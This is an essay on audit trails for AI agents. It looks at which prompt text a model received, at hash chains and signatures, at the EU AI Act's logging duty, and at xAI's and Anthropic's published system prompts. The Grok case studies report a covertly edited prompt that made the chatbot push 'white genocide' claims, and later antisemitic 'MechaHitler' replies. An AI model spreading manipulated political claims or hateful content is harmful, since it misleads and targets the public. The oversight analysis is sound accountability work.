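# Recording what an AI agent was given to know: versioned and signed context, and the limits of audit trails

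## What an agent is given, and what an ordinary log leaves out

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or paying out money, and other software carries them out. The same model may act differently when given different text, so anyone who later wants to explain an action has to find out which text the model had. An audit trail is a dated record of events that somebody outside the system can check afterwards. Its methods come from accounting and computer security, and they are good at showing whether anyone has altered a record. But an unaltered record can still lack the text the model was given, and most agent logs leave it out.

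### Where the text comes from

The *context* is all the text a model receives for one step. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* counts system instructions, tools, external data and message history among its parts. Different people supply them. The operator, the company that runs the agent, writes the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages. Tool developers, often at another company, write the descriptions of what each tool does. Policies and manuals usually sit in a document store maintained by another department. In *retrieval*, software searches that store and adds the best matches to the context. The user types messages, and tools return results. The context can also include the model's own earlier output, as conversation history or notes from a previous session.

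The *harness*, a program around the model, assembles all of this, runs the tool calls and usually writes the log. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) explains that model calls are stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the harness sends it again. The harness therefore has to rebuild the context at every step. Current interfaces sort the pieces into messages with four roles (system, user, assistant and tool). The role doesn't reliably show who wrote the text, since one shop's harness may put a refund policy in a system message and another's may deliver the same policy as a tool result.

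Even the system prompt isn't always a single document. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OPENDEV, a coding agent that assembles its system prompt from separate sections at run time and loads some rules only under certain conditions. A saved copy of the template is therefore not enough to determine what the harness sent on a given day. Long sessions make this harder. When a conversation nears the model's context limit, Anthropic's Claude Code has the model summarize the history, then continues from the summary and the five most recently accessed files. Anthropic warns that heavy summarizing can drop details that only turn out to matter later, and *Ghost in the Context* (2026) studies the case where the missing detail is a policy. The *model-visible prompt* is the exact text sent to the model for one step, after all the selecting, cutting and summarizing.

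### A refund on 3 June

Take an invented shop whose agent handles refunds. Version 3 of the refund policy allows 30 days from purchase. Version 4 allows 14, and it covers every request from 1 June onwards, whenever the customer bought the item. On 3 June a customer asks to return something after 20 days, and the agent pays. Under version 4 that refund is a mistake. (The clause about requests matters. The customer bought the item on 14 May, under version 3, and a policy that went by purchase date would have made the refund correct.)

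The log's three entries show that the shop deployed the agent on 12 May, a reviewer passed it on 20 May, and the agent approved the refund on 3 June. The entries are accurate, but none identifies a policy. The review came twelve days before version 4 took effect, so it is weak evidence about how the agent behaves under the 14-day rule.

At least three histories fit this log:

- **The broken rule.** Version 4 was in the model-visible prompt and the model approved the refund anyway. The fault lies in the model's behaviour, and perhaps also in a refund tool that pays out without a check of its own.
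- **The stale store.** Someone put version 4 on the shop's website, but nobody updated the agent's document store, which still served version 3. The model applied the policy it received. The fault lies with whoever maintains the store.
- **The cut text.** Retrieval returned version 4 early in a long conversation, and the harness later removed it to make room. By the time of the refund the prompt contained no refund policy at all. The fault lies in the harness.

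These failures need very different repairs. A better model would still follow version 3 if the store served it, and an up-to-date document store would not fix a harness that discards policies.

An investigator has to separate three questions: which text was in force, which text reached the model, and which text affected the output. For the refund, version 4 was in force in every history, but the model received version 4, version 3 or no policy, depending on the history. The third question is the hardest, because a match between text and action doesn't show that the text affected the action. If version 3 was in the prompt, the model seems to have followed it when approving a 20-day refund, but it might have approved the same refund without any policy because the customer's message was insistent.

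Running the step again can give a result that is hard to interpret. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, points out that an auditor who replays a decision may get a different answer and be unable to tell why. The cause could be sampling (the element of chance in how a model picks its words), a new version of the model, or a change in the input. The survey recommends recording the model version, the configuration and the retrieved context with each decision, so that the auditor can rule out some of these causes.

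### What standard logging would have kept

The shop's three-line log is an exaggerated example, but a more serious log could fail in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for software logs, and its rules for AI systems are a fair guide to ordinary practice. In the version on its website in April 2026, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the model, the data source and the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out. System instructions and input messages are "opt-in", so they stay out of the log unless a developer switches them on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives the default as "Don't record instructions, inputs, or outputs." It also advises against logging tool definitions by default, because of their size.

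Ordinary logs leave out prompts for decent reasons. Prompts are long, cost money to store, and often contain personal data that the engineers reading the logs should not see.

For the refund, though, the default log would contain an agent version, which is not a policy version, and the identifier of a document store, which is the same store in all three histories. Suppose the shop had opted in to recording retrieved documents. The conventions ask for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, and they don't ask for a version. If the shop overwrites its policy page in place, the entry would read something like "refund-policy, 0.95" whether the store served version 3 or version 4. It would read the same if the harness cut the policy a minute later. Opting in to the full input messages would help a great deal more, although the conventions also let the logging software truncate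 long messages, which could remove the very passage in dispute. (OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* have moved to a repository of their own, so these details may change.)

### The wider idea of an audit trail

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) start from a similar story in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, about an invented bank whose assistant, BankGPT, answers customers' mortgage questions. A customer follows its guidance, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. To investigate, the bank needs to know which fine-tuned model was live in that channel, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, who approved the deployment and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix. According to the paper, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers,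 configuration files and email threads in many organizations.

The paper proposes a single chronological record that combines technical events with human decisions such as approvals and waivers. The most useful part for agents is a short passage on systems that a company adapts by configuration instead of retraining. It recommends treating prompts, retrieval indexes, tool schemas (the formal descriptions of a tool's inputs) and safety policies as "versioned assets", with a name and a date on every change. If a shop followed this advice, its record would either include the switch to version 4 or be noticeably missing an entry for it, and the stale store would be easy to find.

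The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues describe would still not distinguish the broken rule from the cut text, because it records configuration changes, and a harness can trim a long conversation without making one. Their prototype does log a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each request to a service. If that service is the shop's chat page, the hash covers the customer's message but not the prompt that the harness built from it. Ojewale and colleagues also state that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. In the BankGPT case, the bank still has to analyze logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice.

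### Digests, chains, signatures and anchors

Most proposals for stronger records use the same few tools from cryptography.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, its *digest*. Changing "14 days" to "15 days" produces a completely different digest. We can call the digests of the two refund policies D3 and D4. If the log entry for 3 June contains D3, the shop can compute the digests of its archived policies and see that version 3 matches. The shop needs the archive because nobody can turn a digest back into the text. A stray space also changes the digest, so a mismatch shows that the bytes differ, but the rule may be the same.

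In a *hash chain*, every log entry includes the digest of the entry before it. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, write the rule as

h_i = SHA256(h_{i−1} ‖ R_i)

where R_i is the new entry, h_{i−1} is the previous digest, the two bars mean "joined end to end", and SHA256 is a common hash function. Say the refund is entry 812. If an embarrassed manager later changes D3 to D4 in that entry, to hide the stale store, the stored digest for entry 812 no longer fits. The manager would have to recompute it and every digest after it.

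Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge that somebody with full control of the log can do exactly that. It is even easier to delete entry 812 and everything after it, which leaves a shorter chain with no broken link. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the trail. This is true if entries are missing from the middle, but if the end is missing, it is true only when the auditor has a later digest from somewhere else.

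A *signature* is a value made from a text with a private key, which anyone with the matching public key can check. If the head of customer service signs version 4 on 28 May, the shop can later show that the holder of that key signed those exact bytes. The harness can sign log entries too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) requires a signature on every record when it is written. But a valid signature on entry 812 shows only which key signed it. If a bug makes the harness log D4 after it has cut version 4 from the prompt, the entry will be false but its signature will still be valid. Anyone who obtains the harness's key can also rewrite the chain and sign it again.

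The shop can therefore lodge a copy of the latest chain digest, called an *outside anchor*, with a party it doesn't control, such as a timestamping service. If it does this every midnight, any change to entry 812 after the end of 3 June will produce a chain that no longer leads to the lodged digest, so the manager can tamper with the entry undetected only before that midnight.

All of this protects *integrity*, meaning the entries haven't changed since the system wrote them. *Completeness*, meaning the log contains everything it should, requires other measures. If the harness never recorded which policy was in the prompt, the chain preserves that gap. Tallam asks for records that at least distinguish a missing entry from a moment when nothing happened.

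### Two dates for one policy

A version number isn't enough to establish which text of a policy was in force, because the policy's *in-force time*, the period in which it applies, can differ from its *record time*, when the system received or stored it. Database specialists have long kept both times, and *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) defines them for an agent's memory as valid time and recording time.

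Suppose version 4 of a policy applies from 1 June but reaches the document store on 4 June. Version 4 was in force on 3 June, but a search that day would have returned version 3 because the store was out of date.

A system that keeps only one date doesn't record that gap. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes the general point that a single timeline can't distinguish a change in the world after a decision from a later correction to the system's records. An auditor who looks in July and finds only that "30 days" became "14 days" on 4 June can't tell whether the shop changed its rule that day, in which case the refund was fine, or the store was updated three days after the rule changed, in which case the refund was wrong.

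LEDGER would get this case wrong because it dates each value from the message that reports it. "We migrated last Tuesday" would count from the day somebody typed it. Islam and colleagues list this among their assumptions. In the shop, such a memory would start the 14-day rule on 4 June, and the mistaken refund would look correct. *post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) describes a search engine that keeps both dates and can search by either. However, it fills in the period of validity only where the document states one and otherwise treats the fact as always valid, so version 4 would need to include "from 1 June" in its own text.

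The store can also receive a rule before it takes effect. If version 4 arrives on 25 May and the agent uses it to refuse a 20-day refund on 28 May, the agent has applied the rule too early. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues record both dates for laws because a legal text is often available before it applies.

*Quipu* (2026) notes as a further weakness that databases with both dates usually apply them to data and keep only the latest version of the rules. A shop using such a database could reconstruct every order from May but not its refund policy at the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the question "what was the policy when this contract was signed?" as a reason to keep both dates.

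### The smallest record that would do

The shop can tell the three histories apart if it keeps a list of policy versions, with their digests and in-force dates, and adds one line to the log for each refund. The line records the refund number, the time, and the digest of the refund policy as it appeared in the model-visible prompt, or "none" if the prompt contained no refund policy.

| History | In force on 3 June | Policy digest in the log line |
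|---|---|---|
| The broken rule | D4 | D4 |
| The stale store | D4 | D3 |
| The cut text | D4 | none |

The harness has to compute the digest from the text it sends, after the last cut. If it logs what retrieval returned, the log will show D4 for both the broken rule and the cut text. The harness also has to write "none" explicitly, because an empty field could equally mean that the logging failed. A second digest, of the document as retrieved, would show whether the harness cut a policy or never fetched it.

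Existing designs come close to recording which version of a policy the model read. VeriWeave Govern ties each decision to the digest of a set of policies, and Tallam's records name the policy clauses behind a decision. But in both, the policy is the one that a separate program used to check the agent's proposed action. That program could have version 4 while the model was reading version 3.

The single line works only when the harness inserts the whole policy. If it inserts a summary ("refunds are available for a limited period"), the digest matches neither version, and the investigator needs the prompt itself. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping prompts in separate storage with its own access rules and logging a reference to them. Its April 2026 text still had a to-do for defining a common way to record those references. If the log also held a digest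 of the whole prompt next to the reference, the investigator could check that the stored prompt is the one the harness logged on 3 June.

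## The EU AI Act's logging duty

One extra line in the log would have settled the refund case, but a company can leave that line out unless a contract or a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logs from "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Others are high-risk because they form part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that is already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A shop's refund agent almost certainly belongs to neither group, so the logging duty would not apply to it. The wording of the duty still matters here because lawmakers rarely have to write down what an AI system's log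 is for.

### What Article 12 requires

The first paragraph of Article 12, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. This is a design requirement, so the software must be able to write a log by itself, and a log that staff fill in by hand would not satisfy it. Other articles specify who keeps the log.

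The second paragraph sets out the log's purposes. The log must capture events that help people notice when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a "substantial modification". It must also help the provider, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, track the system's performance after sale. It must let the deployer, the organization that uses the system, monitor it in operation. The level of traceability required depends on the system's purpose.

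The Act does not define "event". Article 12 doesn't mention instructions, retrieved documents or model versions, and it doesn't specify who writes the log or whether anyone signs it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software company JFrog, finds that the Act's rules on logs and human oversight don't define a format for an agent session.

The Act defines "substantial modification" narrowly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a copy of the text with the Act's definitions inserted, it means a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. A new policy changes what an agent does, but anyone who sells an agent that follows written policies expects customers to edit them, so an ordinary edit would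 rarely qualify.

### The four items for biometric searches

The third paragraph is much more definite, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of suspects. For these systems the log must contain, at a minimum:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
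- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The reference database is the closest thing in Article 12 to a policy version. If the police stop someone after a false match, an investigator can learn from the log which list produced it. But the rule only requires the log to identify the database, not its contents at the time of the search, and a watchlist may change daily. A log that records "missing persons list" beside every search arguably complies, even if somebody removed the matching photograph the next morning. The refund log had the same weakness when it recorded "refund-policy" for both versions.

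An equivalent line for policy text would therefore have to be a little stricter. It might read:

> the version of each policy text in the model's input when it made the decision, or a statement that the input contained none

This describes the extra log line from the refund case in legal wording. The deployer would again need a list of versions and the dates each was in force alongside it.

The Act defines "input data" as data provided to or acquired by a system "on the basis of which the system produces an output", which seems to cover a policy in a prompt. But Article 12 uses the term only in its paragraph on biometric searches, and mostly for inputs that led to a match.

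### The refund log, moved to an employer

The logging duty doesn't apply to the shop, so we'll test the same kind of log in a case where it does. Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen job applications. Version 3 of its hiring policy requires five years' experience, and version 4, in force from 1 June 2028, requires three. On 3 June the agent rejects an applicant with four years' experience. The log has the same three entries as the shop's, except that it records a rejection instead of a refund.

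Three lines are probably too few, so the provider could have its software automatically record the agent's version, the start and end of each session, every tool call, every error and every outcome as well. The employer could then see if rejections jump in June or if a tool keeps failing, and the provider could compare results across customers. These records would serve each purpose in Article 12 reasonably well, but they still wouldn't show whether the model had version 3 of the policy, version 4 or no policy at all.

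So a provider could plausibly comply and still be unable to name the policy version. I would not call that safe, however, because a regulator would have a decent argument against it. An outdated hiring rule can harm people's fundamental rights, for example if the five-year requirement screened out more women than men. The regulator could say that the policy change, and the agent's failure to receive it, were events relevant to identifying that risk. Some engineers already read the article broadly. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide bases the practice of giving each training and reference dataset a unique identifier on the article's purpose of identifying risks, and a policy document is fairly similar to reference data.

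Article 12 does not apply yet, so nobody has had to decide the point. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) reads the article as requiring records without specifying which ones would settle a given claim.

### Who keeps the logs

Article 19 (reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page) requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate. Article 26 (on the European Commission's *Article 26* page) places a matching duty on deployers. Each party is responsible only for logs under its control, and must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and similar institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

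The provider and the employer are likely to control different records. If the provider hosts the screening agent, it controls the log, while the employer controls the document store with the hiring policy. Both articles cover automatically generated logs, which don't include an archive of old policies. The provider might keep a log entry with the digest of version 3 while the employer overwrites version 3 itself. The digest would then match no text that anyone still has, and the investigator would learn only that the model had not received version 4. A rule that requires logging policy versions would also need to require keeping their texts.

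The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a dispute about a job. The log of a rejection on 3 June could disappear in early December, before a slow complaint reaches anyone who would ask for it. The amended Act (on EUR-Lex) gives the AI Office, the European Commission's own AI regulator, five years from an infringement to use its powers over the systems it supervises directly. A careful provider might decide to keep hiring logs for years.

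The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order bars the company from deleting a log, but it can't recover a policy version that the harness never recorded.

Part of an agent's context comes from suppliers, who write the tool descriptions and may run the model. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and these suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A provider could use that agreement to require notice whenever a tool description changes. But the requirement exempts suppliers who offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, so the provider would have to store its own copy of each of their tool descriptions.

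### The new dates

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. According to its recitals, the postponement was due to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 is unchanged, but they now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products.

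It also left a wide exception for older systems. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before its application date only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the employer had deployed the same agent in November 2027, the Act's logging duty might never have applied to it.

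It isn't obvious what counts as a significant design change in an agent. Replacing "five years" with "three years" in a document store surely doesn't count. Replacing the underlying model might count, and so might rewriting the system prompt so that an assistant for recruiters becomes a program that rejects applicants by itself. A provider that wants to rely on the exception would be wise to keep dated versions of its prompts and configuration, since it may have to show how little has changed.

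### Two standards in draft

Technical standards could still supply much of the detail that Article 12 lacks. Once the Commission lists a European standard under the AI Act in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so for most companies the standard will matter more in practice than the article.

Two relevant standards are in preparation. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging. The cover of an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), gives voting dates from November 2025 to February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage, and Zhao dates its latest step within that stage to 28 August 2026. The European one, prEN 18229-1, is written for the AI Act and includes ISO/IEC 24970 among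 its required references. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and by the end of September its official status was "Under Approval". iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page lists a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III date.

Little of the draft standards' content is public. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page describes the standard as providing common capabilities, requirements and an "information model" for logging events, but doesn't list the fields. The free preview of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), stops before the requirements. The German standards body, DIN, sells the full draft from €90.50, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page.

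The preview includes a table of contents, which follows Article 12 closely. For biometric identification, each of the four items has its own heading, including the reference database. For everything else, the headings describe events by purpose, such as those that indicate a potential substantial modification or support monitoring after sale. According to the introduction, the standard will include "requirements for how to determine exactly which events are logged", which suggests that the provider will work out its own list by a set method. Another heading covers continual reassessment of that list. No heading mentions prompts, instructions or policy texts, but a requirement to log them could still appear under a broader heading or in the international standard's information model.

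There may not be much time to add a policy-version field to the draft standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to speed up their AI work (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the comment round on a draft goes well, they can publish it without a formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. The first edition might therefore appear without the field even if someone pointed out this summer that it was missing.

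### Personal data in the prompt

Data protection law restricts the obvious remedy, which is to log everything the model received. The screening agent's prompt contains a CV, perhaps with a photograph, an employment gap due to illness and a home address. Under the amended Article 2 on EUR-Lex, EU data protection law still applies to personal data handled to meet the AI Act's duties. The main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, and it often lets people have their data erased.

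An organization can refuse to erase data that a legal obligation requires it to keep. Article 12's vague wording is therefore a problem for the employer as well as the investigator. If the Act required the log to contain the full prompt, the employer could cite that requirement. Since it requires "events", a rejected applicant can fairly ask why the employer needs to store a copy of the CV.

A digest kept in place of the text can still be personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and a digest stored next to an application number relates to the applicant. A digest can also reveal the original text. A century has about 36,500 dates, so anyone with the bare digest of a date of birth can hash them all in a moment and find the match. A full prompt is much harder to guess, but someone who has the CV, the policy and the template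 might rebuild it exactly. The employer can block such guessing by mixing a long secret value into the text before hashing. An auditor then needs the secret to check the digest, and if the employer destroys the secret, nobody can check it.

If the employer deletes the prompt in December but keeps its digest, an investigator can use the digest to check whether a copy found in the provider's backups is exact. Without a copy, the text is lost, and the investigator can prove only that some prompt existed.

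It makes sense to store the parts separately. The hiring policy contains nobody's personal data, so the employer can archive every version for years. The log line can carry a digest of the policy alone, while the CV and the rest of the prompt sit in separate storage and are deleted sooner. The log line is still about the applicant and needs a deletion date too, but it reveals far less than a CV. After the prompt is deleted, an investigator can still match the policy digest to version 3, but can no longer check that the harness really put version 3 in the prompt. I don't see a way around this, because privacy requires deleting the same text that verification requires keeping, and a deletion date only sets how long the check stays possible.

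### Loose wording or a named field

There are good reasons for Article 12 to be vague. It has to cover chatbots that screen applicants, credit-scoring formulas and software inside medical devices, and many of these systems have no prompt. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like today's, and a list of log fields from that year would have missed retrieval and tool descriptions. Detailed logs also cost money, which matters more to small providers than to large ones. A rule requiring full prompts would have created large stores of CVs and medical notes that could be stolen.

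These arguments work well against a duty to log whole prompts but are much weaker against a duty to log a policy version. A digest identifying the version takes up 32 bytes, and the policy contains no personal data. The problem of variety disappears if the rule applies only to systems that receive written policies or instructions while running. Lawmakers also listed the items to be logged for biometric searches, so they had no objection in principle to specifying log fields in a statute.

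The current wording lets the provider decide which events are relevant before anyone knows what the dispute will be about. The provider also has some reason to prefer a log that can't embarrass it. A named field would take that decision away from the provider. It would also help people affected by decisions based on Annex III systems, who have a right under the Act to obtain an explanation, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes in its summary. An employer that can't tell which hiring policy the agent had will struggle to explain a rejection honestly.

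On balance I think the field is worth requiring in a standard or in guidance, which are both easier to revise than the Act. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, including Article 12, and the deployer's duties in Article 26. The Commission could use those guidelines to call for logging the version of each policy and archiving the texts, even if the first edition of the European standard does not.

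## Grok's changed instructions and xAI's published prompts

A developer can also publish its instructions voluntarily. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began doing this in May 2025, after an overnight change to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. When Grok went wrong again in July, xAI eventually blamed a line that was not in the instructions it had published.

### May 2025: a change at 3:15 a.m.

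Users of the social network X can ask Grok a question by typing "@grok" in a post, and it answers publicly. On Wednesday 14 May, many of its answers brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the question was about something else. Those questions covered video games, baseball and the return of the HBO name, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

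xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday. Someone had changed the prompt of the X reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, without authorization, and the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had circumvented its review process. xAI didn't explain how. VentureBeat pointed out that it gave no names and no technical detail about the change, so its explanation left out the very text it blamed.

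Three months earlier, in February, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt, which xAI let users read, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin told critics that the company had reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out. In May, by contrast, outsiders could see only Grok's odd replies and its explanations of them.

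xAI promised three remedies, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it would set up a round-the-clock team to watch Grok's answers.

### July 2025: old instructions return

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). xAI later traced the trouble to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, according to a copy of its statement on a Dutch-language page, *Groks instructies*. The update changed code "upstream" of the bot, and this code unexpectedly appended old instructions. xAI noticed the bad replies in the morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

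To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of Grok's instructions and checking whether its behaviour changed. It blamed three lines, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", told it to reflect the tone of the post, and told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts already in the thread. Ablation is a sensible way to find which text affected an output, but xAI's statement includes no results, such as how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line.

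The statement gives one instruction in two wordings. In the copy, the full list of old instructions has "You tell like it is", while the list of those blamed has "You tell it like it is". A reader would hardly notice the difference, but the two versions would have different digests.

xAI describes its usual tests of the bot's prompt and tools before a release, but doesn't explain how this update got through. The promise from May may not have helped much. It covered employees who modify the prompt, and an engineer who updates the surrounding code isn't obviously doing that. A reviewer could have approved the update without seeing any of the old lines.

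People on X saw the posts and looked for the cause on GitHub, where they found a different line in the published prompt. Over the previous weekend, xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. GitHub showed the line as removed on Tuesday evening, according to a copy of a Verge report on techyes. The software developer Simon Willison guessed on his blog on 10 July that this instruction was part of the problem. Two days later, after xAI's statement, he found that the "not afraid to offend" line did not appear in the published history.

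The published files did contain a little of the old text. Two sentences on the July list, about being "extremely skeptical" and not deferring to mainstream media, were among those the Associated Press had seen on GitHub on 15 May.

Some people doubted that a prompt could fully explain Grok's behaviour. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt change doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism, and that if it did so here, xAI's approach to model safety was too loose. Both explanations could be partly right, since an instruction may set off behaviour that better training would have prevented. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), members of Congress asked xAI to respond in writing by 11 August to questions about its testing.

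### What a commit history can establish

xAI's public repository is called grok-prompts. Programmers change such a repository through *commits*, saved changes that each carry a date and an identifier. Git, the software behind GitHub, computes the identifier from the content and from the identifier of the previous commit, so the history is a hash chain. A reader can see exactly what text xAI published and in what order.

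xAI's published prompts can help outsiders track changes to Grok's instructions. In mid-July 2025, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving an opinion. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis", and Willison could link to the commit and quote the new words the same day.

Journalists have also used the prompt history. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. According to The Decoder, changes such as an instruction to be "politically incorrect" moved the answers to the right. An experiment like this gives good evidence of what a prompt tends to do, but it can't identify which prompt was behind a particular reply.

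The commit dates are less reliable than the text, because whoever makes a commit can choose its date. When Willison turned Anthropic's published prompts into a repository, he gave the commits "fake git commit dates" to match the originals. Copies held by other people are better evidence of when xAI published something. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese blog post dated 16 May, reproduces the first published files, which is rough evidence that they were public by then. Anyone who kept a full copy of the repository could also tell if xAI later replaced its history.

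A commit is much weaker evidence of what Grok was running. In July 2025 Willison described the publishing process as manual and called for the repository to update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. Automatic updates would prevent ordinary delays and forgetfulness, but they might still have missed the July text, which old code added to the prompt. To include that text, xAI would have had to publish the prompt that the code assembled.

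A commit doesn't show which users received the text. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists separate files for the Grok 4 and Grok 3 chat assistants, the "Grok Explain" feature, the bot on X and models served through the API (the interface for other companies' software). The list doesn't include prompts for Grok's personas, such as a romantic companion and a conspiracy theorist. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had exposed those prompts. If xAI tested a new version of a prompt on some of its users, the commit history wouldn't identify them.

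The files are also templates. Volcengine's copy has switches named "disable_search" and "enable_memory", so one file can produce several different prompts. In December 2024 Willison noted that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Search results add more text. After the July incident, Grok 4 could answer "MechaHitler" when people asked for its surname, because it looked itself up online and found the meme. xAI had already deleted the old instructions, but their effects still reached Grok through search results.

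### The repository after 2025

xAI's GitHub page from autumn 2025 shows an update to grok-prompts on 2 September, with 46 open issues and 25 proposed changes waiting. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, from around May 2026, gives the last commit as six months old and rates the project's responsiveness "Inactive". In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products, which suggests he no longer counted xAI.

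xAI did publish other prompts in July 2026, when it released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build. It put everything into a single commit, so readers got the current instructions and no earlier versions. It is unclear whether xAI has resumed work on grok-prompts since the spring, and nobody should assume that the files match what Grok receives in late 2026.

The missing line from July 2025 is still the clearest reported mismatch between xAI's published prompts and the live system. That same week, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to show its system prompt. Willison first thought this meant xAI was becoming less open, then added that a display bug might explain it.

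### Anthropic's dated prompts

Anthropic has published dated system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the first ones were dated 12 July 2024 and that Anthropic promised to record later changes. Readers can use the archive to find out when Anthropic added a particular sentence. For example, Willison noticed that the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 described Claude as "deserving of respectful engagement", and found that Anthropic had added the same sentence to the prompts of two other models on 19 November 2025.

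The archive has large gaps, and Anthropic is now fairly open about them. Anthropic explains on its *System prompts* page that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. An earlier wording of the page lacked this warning, so readers could easily have assumed that the published prompt was the only one. The prompt updates don't apply to the API. The published texts also leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools, as Willison noticed in 2025.

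A user who had web search on therefore can't use the archive to establish which text Claude received. Even so, most large developers publish less. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the main models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or the three Chinese companies it examined.

### A single reply, about a dog show

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok on 14 May, before xAI fixed the problem. She posted a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok answered that the claim of white genocide was "highly controversial" and then discussed attacks on farmers. The exchange raises the question of what an outsider could prove about the instructions behind that reply.

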